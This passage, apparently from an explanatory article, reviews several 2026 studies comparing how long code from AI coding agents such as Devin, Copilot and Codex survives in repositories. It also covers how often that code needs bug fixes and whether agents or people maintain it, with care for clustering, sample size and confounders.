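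In the simplest analysis of Devin's code, the hazard ratio is 0.90 with or without clustering. If lines are treated as independent, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.88 to 0.91, which looks like firm evidence that Devin's code lasts longer. With clustering, the interval runs from 0.43 to 1.89. The standard error is nearly 50 times as large, so the roughly 466,000 lines in that comparison carry about as much information as 200 independent ones.

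To test whether these results could be due to chance, Rahman and colleagues shuffled the tool labels among pull requests 500 times and repeated the analyses. Fewer than 1% of the shuffles produced as many "lasts longer" results as the 13 for supervised tools, while about 35% produced at least as many "changes sooner" results as the three for Devin. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain why code from the supervised tools lasts longer, but the clustered results give no good reason to think that Devin's code changes sooner. The 22 analyses are not independent, because they reuse much of the same data.

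Within the same repositories, code from supervised tools lasted longer than human code in 11 of 22 analyses, while Devin's code showed no clear difference in any. But only 31 repositories contained both Devin's code and human code, so the researchers could reliably detect a difference only if one changed about three times as fast as the other.

A single pull request also has a large effect on Devin's results. It added 36,537 lines, or 42% of Devin's lines in the study, and fewer than 5% of them changed. Devin's hazard ratio is 0.90 if every line counts equally, 1.19 if every pull request does, and 1.56 if every block of consecutive lines does. Counting by line is more useful for estimating how much of a team's code will need changes, and counting by pull request is more useful for knowing what to expect from a typical contribution.

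### Supervision that nobody recorded

The November study defined its two classes by tool name, without recording whether a person had steered the agent or read its code. A developer can discuss every step with Devin, or give Codex a task and merge whatever it returns.

The class names fit Kraishan's review records poorly. Devin and Codex are in opposite classes, but where records existed, pull requests from both typically had one or two quick human reviews. Copilot's had 3.6 on average. The records cover only 5.4% of Codex's pull requests, so they are weak evidence about how closely people usually check its work, but they give no reason to treat the four "supervised" tools as alike.

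The result for the supervised class also comes mainly from Copilot. Within the same repositories, Copilot's hazard ratio was 0.65 (confidence interval 0.46 to 0.95). The intervals for Codex, Cursor and Claude Code all included 1, so code from each may have had the same hazard as human code.

Devin and the supervised tools were also used mostly in different repositories and at different times. Only 10 of the 215 repositories contained code from both classes, and those with Devin's code tended to have more contributors. *Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026), an earlier analysis of the same lines, found that the median pull request from a supervised tool was merged in June 2025, compared with April for Devin. Devin's hazard ratio was 0.95 over the whole period. Among pull requests merged from mid-May onwards, it was 0.61, below the 0.73 for supervised tools. That comparison included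 only 133 of Devin's pull requests, but it suggests that timing could explain some of the apparent gap between the classes.

These results therefore can't show whether supervision makes code last longer. A randomised experiment with agent-only and supervised arms could, if the researchers followed the merged changes for several months.

In *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, Xia and Miller (2026) measured review more directly, by calculating the share of each project's pull requests that were merged without any review. Where that share was 10 percentage points higher, the hazard ratio for agent code compared with human code in the same project was about 6% higher on average. This fits with review removing code that would soon need changing. But projects that skip review may have other poor practices, and the six project characteristics in the analysis explained only 6% of the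 variation between projects.

### Similar lifetimes, more bug fixes

Xia and Miller tracked agent and human code in 182 projects from May 2025 to May 2026. They found no clear difference in how quickly the two kinds of code were changed for any reason (hazard ratio 1.11, confidence interval 0.85 to 1.45). For corrective changes, which include bug fixes, security fixes and reverts, the hazard ratio was 1.49 (1.05 to 2.12).

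These findings are compatible because bug fixes are a small part of all changes. After 180 days, bug fixes had modified 4.0% of agents' lines and 2.7% of people's. If 30% of each group's lines had changed by then, 26% of agents' lines and 27.3% of people's would have changed for other reasons. A small drop in those other changes is enough to offset the extra bug fixes. Xia and Miller found that restyling, new releases and build settings were less likely to change agents' lines than people's.

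The higher rate of corrections also agrees with Takerngsaksiri and colleagues' odds ratio of 1.62. But Rahman and colleagues could not confirm the higher rate when they applied a similar design to the lines in their own data. Their hazard ratio for corrective changes was 0.68 when they sorted commits with keyword rules and 1.37 when they used language models, and either result could be due to chance.

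Commits can be misclassified. For example, a commit whose message begins "fix: update PHP SDK code style" was the first to modify 128 lines that Devin had written, and in 111 of them it changed only names, values or formatting. Keyword rules classify this commit as a bug fix because its message starts with "fix", but two of the three language models classed it as an improvement to existing code. After correcting for the language models' labelling errors, Rahman and colleagues estimated that about a quarter of the commits that modified either agents' or people's code fixed a defect.

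*To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?* (Sawada, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) even found that files created by agents received fewer fixes than files created by people. It compared 508 files of each kind from the same 100 repositories. Fixes made up 11.7% of later commits to the agents' files and 16.8% of those to the people's files, while new features made up 21.8% and 15.1%, respectively. The agents' files also had about half as many commits in their first month as the people's.

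That sample contains only new files, so it leaves out the damage an agent can do when it edits existing code, such as the shop's login regression. The researchers also point out that developers may avoid agents' files because they are hard to understand, and that some of the files may need few fixes because nobody uses them.

On balance, agents' merged changes probably need more repairs than people's. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues have the most direct evidence, because they checked whether each fix repaired the original change. The size of the difference is uncertain, and the difference may be smaller for current models. All of these studies except Xia and Miller's use the same collection of agents' pull requests, which ends around the start of August 2025.

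### Who maintains agent code

Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found 263 verified fixes to agents' changes. The agent that made the original change opened 69.6% of these fixes, people opened 27.4% and other agents opened 3.0%. But Sawada and colleagues found that people made 83% of all later commits to files that agents had created.

Agents can make most of the fixes to agent-written code but only a small share of all the changes to it. Suppose the shop's agent-written files receive 100 later changes in six months. Ten of them fix mistakes, and the agent makes seven of those. The other 90 add features, adjust prices or update text, and the agent makes eight of those. The agent has made 70% of the fixes but only 15% of all the changes.

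The published figures vary with what each study counted:

| Study | What it counted | Agents' share |
|---|---|---|
| Takerngsaksiri and colleagues | Verified fixes within 30 days | 73% |
| Xia and Miller | Lines modified by bug fixes | Just under half |
| Sawada and colleagues | All later commits to agent-created files | 17% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Commits that first modified agents' lines | 12% |

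The share of later changes that agents make also depends on how long a study tracks the code. In the November study, agents opened 25.5% of the pull requests that modified Devin's code within 30 days, but 13.7% of those over the full period. When Devin changed its own code, it typically did so within three days. Rahman and colleagues examined 20 of these changes and found that 14 continued the original work or were the next in a series of similar pull requests. Such changes are often part of finishing the job, and they make up a larger share of the total when a study stops after a month.

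The studies also differ in what they count as an agent's work. Commits that Codex writes usually carry the developer's name. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues could recognise a fix from Codex because their data label the whole pull request. Sawada and colleagues looked up the author of each commit, as did Rahman and colleagues, so both would usually count the same fix as human. When Rahman and colleagues also counted commits that named an agent as co-author as agent work, the human share fell from 87.7% to 83.7%. The true human share is probably lower still, because many developers use agents without leaving a trace in the commit.

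Even so, a team that adopts agents shouldn't expect them to take over maintenance by themselves. Agents may also do worse on later tasks when they build on their own changes. In a controlled test reported in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (Pan and Zhang, 2026), agents solved 5.6 percentage points fewer later tasks when they started from their own earlier changes instead of the developers' changes.

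An agent that writes a fix may not have found the mistake. For example, if a customer complains about being locked out and a developer asks Copilot to repair the login page, the fix counts as the agent's because Copilot opens the pull request. None of these studies recorded who noticed the problem. In BOBA-Bench, agents repaired only a minority of their mistakes when nobody pointed them out, so people may have noticed many of the problems that agents fixed in real projects.
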